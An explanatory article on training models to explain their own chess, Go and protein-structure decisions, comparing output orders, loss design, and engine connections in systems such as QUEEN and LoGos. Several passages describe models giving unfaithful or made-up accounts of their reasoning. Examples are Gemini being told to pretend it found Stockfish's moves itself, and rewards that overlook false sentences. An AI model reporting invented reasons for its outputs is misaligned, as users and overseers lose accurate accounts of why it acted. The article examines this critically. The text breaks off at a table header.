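# Training a Model to Explain Its Own Go, Chess or Protein-Folding Decisions: Feasibility and Cost

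## Engines that play or fold without giving reasons

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any human, and since 2020 they have predicted protein shapes well enough for biologists to use the results in everyday work. None of these programs gives reasons. A chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, returns a move, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, returns a shape, each along with a few numbers. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call chess engines "silent experts", a term that also fits protein predictors.

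Language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, will by contrast give a fluent reason for almost any move, but they have mostly played too weakly for the reason to be of much use. This has led to interest in a single model that can find the strong move or the accurate structure and also explain why it chose it.

### What a chess or Go engine outputs

A chess engine combines an evaluator, which estimates how good a position is, with a search procedure, which tries out moves and replies. Programmers wrote the evaluator by hand for Deep Blue, the first engine to defeat a world champion. Today's engines use a neural network as the evaluator, a large set of numerical weights that developers adjust by training. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is typical. Bhaskar and colleagues use a version with 240 million weights that plays at a near-superhuman level even without search. For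 any position, the network outputs only a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and it cannot produce text.

Go programs work in much the same way. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. David Wu, the creator and main developer of the Go program KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that its network takes a board position and outputs the most plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo used a separate network for each job. Programmers still use the names Silver (2016) and his co-authors gave them: the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and the value network, which predicts the winner.

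When a Go program estimates a 70 percent chance of winning, the number measures how unsure the program is, not a property of the position. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so every position already has a fixed result under perfect play. Attila Egri-Nagy and Antti Törmänen, two Go researchers whom *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* quotes, point out that an all-knowing network would only ever output 0, 50 or 100 percent.

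Search improves on these initial outputs. On an internal board, the program tries each of the moves the network rates most probable. It runs the network again on the resulting positions, adds the likely replies, and repeats. It then uses the estimates from the ends of this tree to update its estimates for the first moves, so a move that looked good drops in the ranking if the search finds a strong reply. The result is a better choice of move, a better win estimate, and a principal variation, which is the sequence of best moves the program expects from both sides. Chess engines usually attach a score in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn.

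*mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017) reports results from HiraBot's developer, who tested the Go program with search against the first choice of its own policy network. Searching one move deep won 55.8 percent of 1,000 games, a gain of 40 Elo. Searching six moves deep won 96.3 percent of 540 games, a gain of 556. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The source is a mailing-list post about a simple kind of search, so the exact numbers don't transfer to other programs. But a gap that large means that much of an engine's decision can lie outside the network, in a tree of positions that no human reads.

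Some programs display their internal numbers. AutoGo, a Go program that people can play online, has a teacher mode meant to show players where the program would move "and why". The "why" consists of the raw move probabilities, the raw win estimates and the win estimates after search. A player can see when search overturned the network's initial assessment of a move, but still has to work out what was wrong with that assessment.

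The scores can also conflict. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* reproduces an analysis of a position from one of AlphaGo's games against the professional player Fan Hui. The policy network gave 60 to a natural, solid-looking move and 35 to an invasion of the lower right corner. The value network put the invasion first, with 54, and many other moves close behind at 50. The scores show that the two networks ranked the moves differently, but readers need their own knowledge of Go to work out why.

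A principal variation is more helpful, at least for some readers. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say it helps most when the human could have found the idea and it depended on one key move later in the sequence. More often, they say, the program chooses a move because it evaluates the whole board better than the human does, and a list of moves conveys little of that evaluation.

### What a structure predictor outputs

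A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. A structure predictor takes the amino acid sequence and outputs coordinates for the atoms. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate that part of the structure is. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that DeepMind used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, and that over 3 million researchers now use the resulting database.

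Biologists check a predicted protein structure by comparing it with one determined by experiment. One common measure of their similarity is the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two structures that score above 0.5 generally share the same overall fold.

Like a chess engine, AlphaFold outputs an answer and an estimate of how good that answer is. But it has no counterpart to the principal variation, the line of expected moves that a chess player who doubts the engine's choice can at least play through on a board. If a biologist doubts a loop in a predicted protein, a low confidence score is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what in the sequence led to that loop.

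### Move 37

The best-known example of an engine making a move without giving a reason is from March 2016, when AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, counting both players' moves, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, but farther from the edge of the board than players normally do. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. One viewer, writing years later in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, remembers the commentator Michael Redmond placing the stone on his demonstration board and then moving it elsewhere because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1.

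AlphaGo gave no reason for the move. Google reported afterwards that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, which explains why the commentators were startled but has no bearing on whether the move was good. AlphaGo also produced an estimate of its chances of winning. According to American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from about the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. They could not reconstruct the grounds for its estimate.

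People supplied their own reasons for move 37. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, wrote on the day of the game that the move made two of AlphaGo's odd-looking earlier moves work together, and that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory there. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* stresses the stone's influence towards the centre and the north of the board, where Lee felt he had to defend. Both accounts are sensible, and both may be right, but there is no one except AlphaGo to ask, a problem that *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raises about the commentators' opinions in general.

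Experts still disagree about how much the move mattered. Hassabis calls it decisive because, a hundred or so moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Wu says in the online discussion that stronger modern programs' evaluations change little around that move, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options that were about equally good. Wu's view is better supported because it rests on a new analysis by stronger programs, though that analysis also consists of win estimates.

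Wu also doubts that anyone could put the reason into words. A recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 percent before any search, so finding it seems to depend on pattern and feel rather than long calculation. The variations are not complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will prove useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu thinks it would be difficult to give an explanation that is "real" as opposed to "merely curiosity-stopping". The interpretability researcher Been Kim is more hopeful. In a talk that AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises, she placed move 37 among the things for which only machines have a representation, and argued for developing a language, probably unlike any human one, that would help people understand more of them. If Wu is right, some strong moves have no honest short explanation, and training a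 model to explain every move will push it towards inventing explanations for them.

### Explaining one's own move and explaining someone else's

Six months after the match, DeepMind published long commentaries on the games. American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that Fan Hui had written them with two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, and that they included AlphaGo's assessments from during play. Those assessments were numbers, so the reasons in the commentaries came from the three professionals.

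Commentary differs from a player's explanation of its own decision. A commentator says what is good or bad about a finished move, and can do this very well without knowing anything about how the player chose it. Bhaskar and colleagues draw the same distinction between earlier language models, which commented on moves they were given, and more recent ones, which must first choose a move and then give the reasoning behind it.

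If a company sends a chess engine's move to a chatbot and prints the chatbot's explanation under the move, the chatbot is a commentator, like Fan Hui and his colleagues but a weaker player. Users, however, see one system that plays and explains. A model that produces both the move and the text could report its own reasons for the move, but it isn't guaranteed to, and readers can't tell whether it has from how fluent the text is.

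### Three questions to ask of an explanation

A simple chess position shows what can go right and wrong. Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. White has a king on g1 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and no piece guarding the back rank, the row where the black king stands. It is White's turn, and moving the rook to e8, written Re8, is checkmate.

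The three questions to ask, in order, are whether the answer is good, whether the stated facts are true and support it, and whether those facts caused it.

An explanation of a chess move might read, "Re8 is mate. The rook checks the king along the back rank and covers f8 and h8, Black's own pawns block the other squares, and no black piece can capture the rook or step in between." We call this explanation correct because every statement in it is true and together they show that the move wins.

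Another explanation might be "Re8 wins because the rook attacks the pawn on f7, which Black cannot defend." A rook moves in straight lines, so it does not attack f7 from e8, and the black king defends that pawn anyway. Re8 is still a perfect move, so a model's playing strength alone is not evidence that its explanations are true. A true statement can also fail to explain the move. "White has a rook and Black has none" is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if White moved the rook to e2, so it gives no reason to prefer Re8.

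The third question is harder because a correct explanation may still misreport how the model chose its move. A model might play Re8 and print the correct explanation word for word after training on many games in which a rook wins by landing on the last row, in front of a king shut in by three unmoved pawns. It could have learned to play Re8 whenever that pattern appears, without any internal step that checks whether Black guards the back rank. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually caused the answer. Researchers test for this by, for example, changing one of the stated facts and watching whether the move changes. If a black rook is placed on a8, Re8 loses White's rook. A model that still plays it was probably not relying on an unguarded back rank in the original position, even if it wrote that it was.

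Existing measures mostly address the first two questions. Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations by accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They use the model's playing strength as a proxy for accuracy, test substantiation on tactical puzzles, and have another language model rate coherence. An explanation could do well on all three and still leave out the real cause of the move.

Checkmate in one is also about as easy to explain as a move can be, because the principal variation is a single move long and contains nearly the whole reason. Most chess moves are harder to explain than this rook move and easier than move 37, and a protein structure has no sequence of moves to play through. Developers can have the model write its explanation before, after or alongside the answer, but they face the same two questions in each case. Can they train one model to give both a strong move or an accurate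 structure and an explanation that is correct and faithful? And how much playing strength or accuracy does the model lose by explaining itself, and how much more time and computing does it need?

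## How one model can output both an answer and a reason

If a model explains its own answers, its developers have to decide whether it outputs the answer or the explanation first. Let x be the input, such as a chess position or an amino acid sequence, a the answer and e the explanation. Then p(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to input x, and p(a|x,e) is the probability that it does so after writing e.

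### Before, after or alongside

In explanation-first output, the model writes its text and then chooses an answer. The probability of a particular pair is

p(e|x) · p(a|x,e)

A language model computes each new word from all the words before it, including its own, so an explanation written before the answer can change the answer. The drawback is that the user has to wait for the model to finish the explanation before getting a move.

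Answer-first output reverses this:

p(a|x) · p(e|x,a)

The move is available immediately, but nothing the model writes afterwards can change it, so the model will explain a bad move instead of correcting it.

In parallel output, the network turns the input into internal states, h for short. One output part computes the answer from these states and another computes the text:

p(a|h) · p(e|h)

The model can output its answer before it generates the text, and the text can't change the answer. The two are connected only because the model produces both from the same states.

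The explanation-first and answer-first products both equal p(a,e|x), the probability of the pair, so an ideal model could output the same pairs in either order. Real models can do only a limited amount of computing per word. Writing the explanation first lets them do more computing before they answer, because they can write down an intermediate result and use it to choose the answer.

In the earlier back-rank mate example, White's rook wins at once by moving from e1 to e8. An explanation-first model might write that Black's king can't leave the back rank and that nothing guards that rank, which makes Re8 the natural next move. But if it writes that the pawn on f7 is Black's weak point, it may well continue with Re7, which attacks the pawn and misses the mate.

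An answer-first model plays Re8 and then writes about the shut-in king. If it had played Re7, it would have explained that move instead, perhaps with the same sentence about the weak pawn.

A parallel model computes its states from the position, then one output part gives Re8 and the other describes the shut-in king. The two should agree here because only one move wins immediately. With a second white rook on d1, Rd8 would also be mate. If each part then chose between the two mates at random, the text would explain the wrong move half the time. Developers can prevent this by feeding the chosen move to the part that writes the text, but that makes the text answer-first.

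Existing systems don't always follow a single order. QUEEN, the chess model that Bhaskar and colleagues built, writes its prose and then prints the best move in a separate field. In a sample output, the prose opens with general remarks about the position and names Qc2 as the best move in its second paragraph, but gives most of its reasons afterward, when it goes through the replies and the alternatives. LoGos, a Go model that Ma, Li and colleagues trained in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), is closer to pure explanation-first, since its training examples work through several candidate moves before a summary names the best one.

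*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) is a clear example of parallel output. Its language model processes a protein twice to predict its structure, then answers questions about the protein from the states it computed on the second pass. Information flows only from the protein to the text, so the user's questions can't affect the predicted structure. *ProtTeX* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model that can describe a structure either before or after generating it.

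### Early systems

In 2018, well before the current chess models, Park, Hendricks and colleagues trained a system to answer questions about photographs and then explain its answers. In *Multimodal Explanations*, they described a network with two parts. The first took a photo and a question, such as whether a meal was healthy, and predicted the answer. The second took the photo, the question and the answer, wrote a short reason ("because it is a hot dog with a lot of toppings"), and marked the region of the image that supported it. For training, they collected about 42,000 human-written explanations of answers to visual questions.

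Park and colleagues also distinguished "introspective" explanations, which reflect how a network reached its decision, from "justification" explanations, which point to evidence that supports the decision. They trained their system to give justification explanations, aiming for correct explanations without trying to make them faithful.

*ChePT*, a Stanford student project by Swingle, Mellsop and Langshur, used the answer-first order for chess. Its network has only 9.6 million weights. It takes the moves so far as a string of characters and writes the next move, followed by a comment on it. The comments contained many spelling and grammar mistakes, particularly later in the game.

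In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues left all the chess judgement to the engine Leela. For a move that someone had already played, Leela supplied labels such as "good" or "blunder" and a suggested alternative, and the language model turned these into a comment. Human judges preferred the comments to those of an earlier system in at least 72 percent of samples. However, the system still comments on moves that others have played rather than explaining its own. *ChessGPT* combined game records with writing about chess in one large dataset and trained example models on both.

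Since 2025, developers have mostly stopped using hand-picked labels and tiny networks trained from scratch. They start with a language model that already writes well and add knowledge of chess, Go or proteins. Some connect the language model directly to the internal states of an expert model that doesn't explain its outputs, and some train it on millions of examples that an expert model has annotated. Several then use reinforcement learning to improve the answers.

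### Training for two outputs

Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. For a model with two outputs, the simplest loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_answer + λ · L_explanation

For a chess move, L_answer is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right move. It is zero if the model is certain of that move and grows as the probability falls. For a protein, L_answer measures the error in the predicted positions of the atoms. L_explanation is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each word of a reference explanation.

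The weight λ sets how much the explanation counts in training relative to the answer. If λ is zero, the model learns nothing about explaining. As λ rises, training becomes more likely to make changes that improve the explanation but weaken the play.

The lengths of the two outputs also affect how much each counts. A move may be a single token (a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit), while its explanation has 300. If every token counts equally, the move contributes one of 301 terms. To make the two outputs count about the same, a developer would have to set λ to about 1/300.

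Developers often set this balance indirectly. Ma and colleagues weighted protein and text tokens equally in ProtTeX, so the mix of training data sets the balance instead of λ. About 73 percent of the 2.46 billion training tokens come from plain structure-prediction examples.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) set the weight explicitly in *Calpha*, a project to make a language model output protein structures. Their loss adds terms for language, for deciding when to predict a structure, and for the structure itself, with the structure term multiplied by 28.9. Dividing the whole loss by 28.9 gives a λ of about 0.035. They chose 28.9 so that the terms would change the model's weights by similar amounts, not because they considered structures more important than words. The language term covers protein exercises and general text, and does not teach the model to give reasons for its structures.

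Another option is to protect the answer by freezing the weights that produce it. Park and colleagues did this in one version of their system, so learning to explain could not change its answers. In a second version they let those weights change. In answer-first and parallel models, the text can't alter the answer to the current question, but if the two outputs share weights, training on explanations can alter the answers to all later questions. Swingle and colleagues took a similar risk when they trained ChePT on comments last and counted only errors in the comment, which amounts to dropping L_answer from that stage.

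A more basic limitation of the formula is that no term compares the model's text with the computation that produced the answer. L_explanation only compares the text with a reference text. A network could therefore nearly minimize both losses by using one process to choose moves and a separate one to imitate a good commentator.

Reinforcement learning on the answer alone doesn't close this gap. Ma and colleagues rewarded LoGos for how highly KataGo ranked its move and for how accurately it predicted the win rate. This encourages analysis that leads to good moves, but a false sentence in the analysis doesn't lower the reward if the move that follows is good.

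### Connecting a silent expert to a language model

A language model represents each token as a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. The updated vectors are its hidden states. A silent expert also has hidden states, but they differ in size and meaning from the language model's, so developers need to translate them before the language model can use them. The expert can then serve as an encoder, which turns a position or protein into hidden states, and the language model as a decoder, which writes text from the translated states.

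**Projected input tokens** are vectors the size of word vectors that a small network produces from the expert's hidden states. The developer inserts them into the language model's input as if they were extra words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh et al., 2026) uses this method for the chess model LLAMIA, converting 1,024 numbers from the second-to-last layer of a Leela network into 32 such vectors. When LLAMIA tries out a move in its text, it can request a new set of 32 for the resulting position.

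**Cross-attention.** Bhaskar and colleagues instead added new layers to the language model that read Leela's hidden states. Leela has one vector for each of the 64 squares, and the language model can use all of them while writing any word. Early layers of Leela feed early layers of the language model, and later layers feed later ones. Each connection's strength starts at zero and grows gradually during training, so that the new layers don't disrupt the language model at first.

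Bhaskar and colleagues compared projected tokens with cross-attention by asking factual questions about chess positions, such as which pieces can give check. With the language model they eventually chose, the two methods scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on three of the four types of question. On the hardest type, about checks, captures and legal moves after a sequence of moves, cross-attention scored 96.1 percent and projected tokens scored 93.2 percent. A third design, which wrote Leela's states directly into the language model's memory of earlier tokens, scored 5 to 10 points lower in early tests, and they dropped it. The comparison tested how well each method conveys the facts of a position, but not whether either one leads to better explanations.

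In the protein systems, the main connection runs in the opposite direction. The language model processes the protein, and an added output component called the **structure head** turns the model's hidden states into coordinates. RumiFold and Calpha both work this way, but they also take their input from a separate protein encoder with frozen weights.

The structure heads of RumiFold and Calpha differ greatly in size. RumiFold's is a single layer with about 45,000 weights. It outputs nine numbers for each amino acid, which fix the position and orientation of that piece of the chain. A layer this simple can't compute a fold, so the shape must already be present in the hidden states, which the model also uses to write its text. Calpha's head is a pretrained structure predictor with 2.86 billion weights. When the language model outputs a special marker, the head generates the coordinates from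 the amino acids' hidden states in 200 steps. Much of the reason for a particular loop could lie in those steps, which the language model can't access.

Calpha also shows that when one model outputs both reasoning and an answer, the reasoning need not affect the answer. Chat models normally process text from left to right. If Calpha does too, nothing it writes after the amino-acid sequence can change its hidden states for the amino acids. Liu and colleagues leave the effect of language reasoning on the coordinates to future work.

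ProtTeX needs no structure head because it represents a protein's structure as tokens. An encoder assigns each amino acid's local shape to one of 512 codes. Ma and colleagues added these codes to the language model's vocabulary, along with 20 tokens for the amino acids. The model generates a structure the same way it generates a sentence, and a separate decoder turns the codes back into coordinates. Because structure and text are both tokens, ProtTeX can use either order.

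The language model can also call an **external tool**. It sends the position to an ordinary chess engine, or the sequence to AlphaFold, and gets the result back as text. This is the easiest connection to build. It works with commercial language models whose weights are not public, and the chess engine or AlphaFold still runs at full strength.

But a tool call leaves the expert's computation unexplained. A chess engine typically returns a few top moves with their probabilities and estimated values, the same kind of numbers that left AlphaGo's commentators to guess at its reasons. Harini and colleagues point out that this omits the probabilities of all the other legal moves, the values of other continuations, and features such as king safety that researchers have found inside engine networks. The language model has to supply the reasons itself, as a commentator does. Similarly, Lu and colleagues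 point out that a language model can call AlphaFold 3 to obtain a structure, but doing so does not teach it how to fold proteins.

Harini and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They trained a second version of LLAMIA with the same language model, engine and method, but gave it only the engine's text summary. Its game commentary scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for the version that also received the 32 vectors. When the 32 vectors came from a general chess encoder instead of Leela, the score was 0.29, so the extra vectors alone don't explain the gain. They call the loss from passing an expert's knowledge through language "verbalization debt".

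Access to hidden states also solves only part of the problem. In both QUEEN and LLAMIA, Leela finishes its computation before the language model writes about the position. The language model can use Leela's representation of the position, but it gets no record of which parts of that representation determined Leela's move.

### Where the training explanations come from

Engine moves and protein databases come without reasons, and developers have tried four ways of getting them.

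People have already written a great deal about chess. Lee and colleagues collected 373,919 comments, each with its position and move, from the website GameKnot, and Swingle and colleagues took about 298,000 examples from the same site. Swingle and colleagues call the writers chess masters, while Lee and colleagues say that members of the site annotate games themselves and that the comments may come from weaker players. Lee and colleagues' description fits the material better, since Swingle and colleagues found jokes and insults among the comments. Lee and colleagues sorted comments into six categories and concentrated on three: descriptions of a move, judgements of its quality, and comparisons with other moves. They left out rationales, the category closest to an explanation.

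Less commentary is available for Go. LoGos learned from about 100,000 comments, and *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes training data that pairs positions with explanations from Go books. Even expert commentary has a weakness as training data for a strong engine, because it teaches the model what a person would say about a move that the model may have chosen for reasons no person has thought of.

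A stronger language model can write explanations on request. To start QUEEN's training, Bhaskar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol analyse 15,000 positions for about $650. They discarded every analysis that recommended an illegal move or one that lowered the expected win rate by more than 10 percentage points, which left 8,602. This filter checks only the move, so a false statement about a good move passes. The analyses also contain GPT-5.6-Sol's reasons, which may be unrelated to why QUEEN later prefers the same move.

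Explanations built from templates contain less invented material. For LoGos, Ma and colleagues used KataGo to annotate more than 10 million Go positions, then inserted its candidate moves, their continuations and the best choice into a fixed template. The resulting text records what KataGo recommended but gives almost no reason for it.

Bhaskar and colleagues tried richer templates for an alternative version of QUEEN. For each move, a program calculated changes in features that chess programmers once defined by hand, such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety, and put up to three of the largest changes into words. After this first stage of training, the alternative version had a rating of 2115, against 1782 for the version trained on GPT-5.6-Sol's text, so the templates did not weaken its play. But the program used Stockfish's neural network, not the hand-defined features, to score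 positions when it searched for good moves. The templates can therefore give accurate reasons that played no part in choosing the move.

The last source is the model's own search. QUEEN proposes three moves in a position and explains each resulting position. A second language model, told to add nothing new, merges these into one explanation of why the best move beats the others. Bhaskar and colleagues keep the result only if its principal variation holds up against the model's original one in a Stockfish comparison. They then train QUEEN on between 150,000 and 285,000 such texts and repeat the process.

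These explanations are closer to the model's own reasons because they describe a comparison the model made. But the trained model writes the same kind of text directly, without doing the separate analyses first. Errors also carry over. For example, if QUEEN wrongly calls a move a fork (a simultaneous attack on two pieces), the merged text can repeat the mistake and the next round of training can reinforce it.

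RumiFold uses a related method for proteins. Lu and colleagues trained it to answer questions about distances and contacts between amino acids, and took the right answers from the structure RumiFold had predicted, even where it differed from the true structure. This teaches the model to report its own output accurately, but a report that two amino acids touch doesn't explain why the model placed them together.

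The table compares the recent systems by the order of their outputs and the way they connect to an expert.

| System | Field | Order | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Chess | Explanation-first by layout, but the prose names the move early | Cross-attention to Leela's hidden states |
| LLAMIA (Harini and colleagues) | Chess, with a small test in Go | Explanation-first when it chooses a move, with engine queries between stretches of text | Projected input tokens, plus the engine's text summary |
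| LoGos (Ma and colleagues) | Go | Explanation-first | None during play; KataGo supplies training data and rewards |
| RumiFold (Lu and colleagues) | Proteins | Parallel | Projected input from a protein encoder; small structure head |
| Calpha (Liu and colleagues) | Proteins | Text or structure on request, with no reasons for its structures yet | Projected input from a protein encoder; large structure head |
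| ProtTeX (Ma and colleagues) | Proteins | Explanation-first or answer-first | Structure codes in the language model's vocabulary |

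## Chess: explanations tied to strong play

Most language models play chess too poorly for their explanations to be worth reading. Training on game records helps them play better. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) mention ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 after training on 20 billion tokens of complete games, but they warn that this kind of training can reduce a model's ordinary language to fragments of chess notation.

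### Reinforcement learning on its own

Hwang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train three open language models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on about 19,200 positions from the puzzles of Lichess, a free chess site. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then named a move. One version of the experiment rewarded only the puzzle's solution. In another, a separate chess network scored every move by its estimated chance of winning, so a decent second-best move still received some reward.

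The graded reward usually worked better, and two of the three models failed completely with the all-or-nothing reward. Even the best versions levelled off at 25 to 30 percent of puzzles solved, whereas chess models rated about 1800 solve 66.5 percent.

To test whether the models only lacked examples of good chess reasoning, Hwang and colleagues first trained two of them on 1,000 analyses by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both then wrote much fuller analyses, but after reinforcement learning their performance levelled off at about the same point as before, and one did worse.

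The problem seems to be more basic. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does some of the time, and these models started with very little chess ability. Before any chess training, they were given a position and one to five legal moves and had to write down the resulting position, which none of them ever did correctly. When they had to pick the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

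One sample output shows that this kind of reward doesn't require an accurate explanation. The model moved its queen to g7, which was checkmate, but in its reasoning it had placed the black king in the center of the board instead of the corner and called the mating move "direct but risky". It may not have needed any reasoning to find the move, because the list of legal moves in its prompt marked Qg7 with #, the sign for checkmate.

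### Learning from an engine's analysis

The obvious remedy is to add chess knowledge before the reinforcement learning. *ChessArena* (2025) describes doing this first with written discussions of chess and then with games that language models had played. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), Tang, Wen and colleagues took the knowledge from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

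Tang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on written analyses of about 39,000 chess puzzles. Stockfish supplied the principal variation for each puzzle, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash turned it into four to ten sentences of analysis. Gemini's prompt also included the opponent's last move and the puzzle's theme and difficulty, and instructed it to write as if it were discovering the solution itself. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on other puzzles, rewarding the model for matching Stockfish's first move.

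The resulting model, C1-4B, found the right first move in 48.1 percent of 900 test puzzles. It scored near zero before training and 40.9 percent after training on the texts alone, about the same as Gemini-3-Flash without Stockfish's help (40.8 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 76.7 percent.

Writing the texts as if Gemini had found the moves itself helped C1-4B play better. In a smaller trial with 8,000 texts, accuracy was 20.1 percent with this pretence and 16.3 percent without it. But the pretence makes the texts doubtful as a record of reasons, because Stockfish found the moves by search and Gemini made up an account of finding them. Tang and colleagues call the resulting explanations faithful, but they tested only whether the first move was right.

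Reinforcement learning raised C1-4B's score on beginner puzzles from 51 to 65 percent, but its score on expert puzzles fell from 26 to 22 percent. Each level had only 100 puzzles, so the four-point drop could be chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning for difficult puzzles may not capture why the moves work, which would leave reinforcement learning little to build on.

Skill at puzzles didn't carry over to whole games either. Bhaskar and colleagues later had C1-4B play 32 games against chess engines, and it lost all of them.

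### How QUEEN reads the board

C1-4B has to work out the position from text. In QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues presented in October 2026, Leela works out the position and SmolLM3 writes the output text. SmolLM3 is a general-purpose language model with 3 billion weights and almost no chess training. Sixteen cross-attention layers connect it to Leela and add about 470 million weights.

At each of these layers, the language model turns its current hidden state into a query, a vector that represents what it is looking for. The layer compares the query with a vector from each of Leela's 64 squares and turns the results into weights w₁ to w₆₄, which add up to 1. It then adds a blend of information from the squares to the language model's hidden state:

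tanh(g) · (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₆₄v₆₄)

Here vᵢ is the information from square i, and g sets the connection's strength. When writing about a weak back rank, for example, the model could give most of the weight to the squares around the black king.

Bhaskar and colleagues also added chess tokens to the language model's vocabulary, one for each square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece. They did this because the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the names of squares inconsistently, and because "bishop" and "knight" have meanings outside chess.

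They then taught the model in four stages to read Leela's hidden states by asking it questions. A program wrote the questions and checked the answers, so this training needed no human annotators. Leela and SmolLM3 stayed frozen, and only the connecting layers and the new tokens changed.

| Stage | Example of a question | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The board now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
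| 2. Possible moves now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| 3. The board after given moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| 4. Possible moves after given moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after the pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

The questions in the last two stages can involve up to eight moves. Bhaskar and colleagues mixed in some questions from the previous stages to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned earlier.

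The stage 3 scores are much higher than the zero that Hwang and colleagues' models scored at tracking a board, but those models had to write out a whole position, which is harder than answering one question about it. The stage 3 questions also cover only facts about the board, not whether a move is good or why.

In the next step, the model trained on explanations for the first time, using the 8,602 analyses by GPT-5.6-Sol that had passed the check on their moves. These taught it a format: prose, a best move, a principal variation, a few other promising moves and an evaluation. From this step on, training also changed SmolLM3's own weights. The model then wrote fluently but still recommended weak moves and sometimes illegal ones.

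### Seven rounds of merged analysis

To improve it further, Bhaskar and colleagues adapted an idea that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957. A position is worth as much as the best position that the player can reach from it. In chess, whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player, so the update is

new value of a position = the largest, over all moves, of −(old value of the next position, for the opponent)

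Suppose a player has three possible moves, which leave the opponent with evaluations of −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns. The first move is best because it leaves the opponent worst off, so the current position is worth +2.25 to the player. If a program repeatedly updates every position's value this way, each round carries information back one move, and a checkmate several moves away eventually affects the value of the current position. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned in a similar way. It searched ahead to get better evaluations, then trained its network to produce them without searching.

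QUEEN's training does this with text. It merges explanations of the positions one move later into an explanation of the current position, which takes the place of the new value. In the next round, the model's explanations of those later positions already include what it learned in the previous round, so each round should extend its lookahead slightly.

Each round starts with about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish. The model proposes three moves for each position. If Stockfish rates all three as clearly inferior, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst one. The model then analyses the three resulting positions. If it recommends a serious mistake or an illegal move in one of them, the program drops the original position and starts again from that one, up to five times. This steers the training towards positions that are slightly too hard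 for the model but lead to positions it can already handle.

Qwen3.8-27B, the language model that merges the texts, must choose the move with the lowest evaluation for the opponent, even if the prose makes another move sound better. Before the merge, the program cuts off each principal variation just before the first serious mistake. The Stockfish comparison after the merge covers only the first move where the merged line departs from the model's original line.

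Bhaskar and colleagues call this self-improvement, which is fair for the prose but less so for the moves, because Stockfish helps at almost every step and even overwrites the number in the final evaluation. Nothing comparable checks the sentences, and Qwen's instructions forbid it to repair the analyses it receives. The analogy with Bellman's update doesn't hold for the explanations, because taking the largest value selects a better move without making the text that comes with it any truer.

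### How well QUEEN plays

Bhaskar and colleagues estimated QUEEN's rating after each of the seven rounds. It started at 1782, rose to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539 over the first four rounds, fell to 2434 in the fifth, and then rose to 2559 and 2697. For comparison, the median player with the Grandmaster title, the highest in chess, is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess. QUEEN is still weaker than Leela and often chooses a different move.

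The table compares QUEEN with four other models. The two middle columns come from 1,000 tactical puzzles, where a "mistake" is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. The last column is a score from 1 to 5 for how accurately the prose uses chess ideas such as forks and pins.

| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line | Conceptual coherence |
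|---|---|---|---|---|
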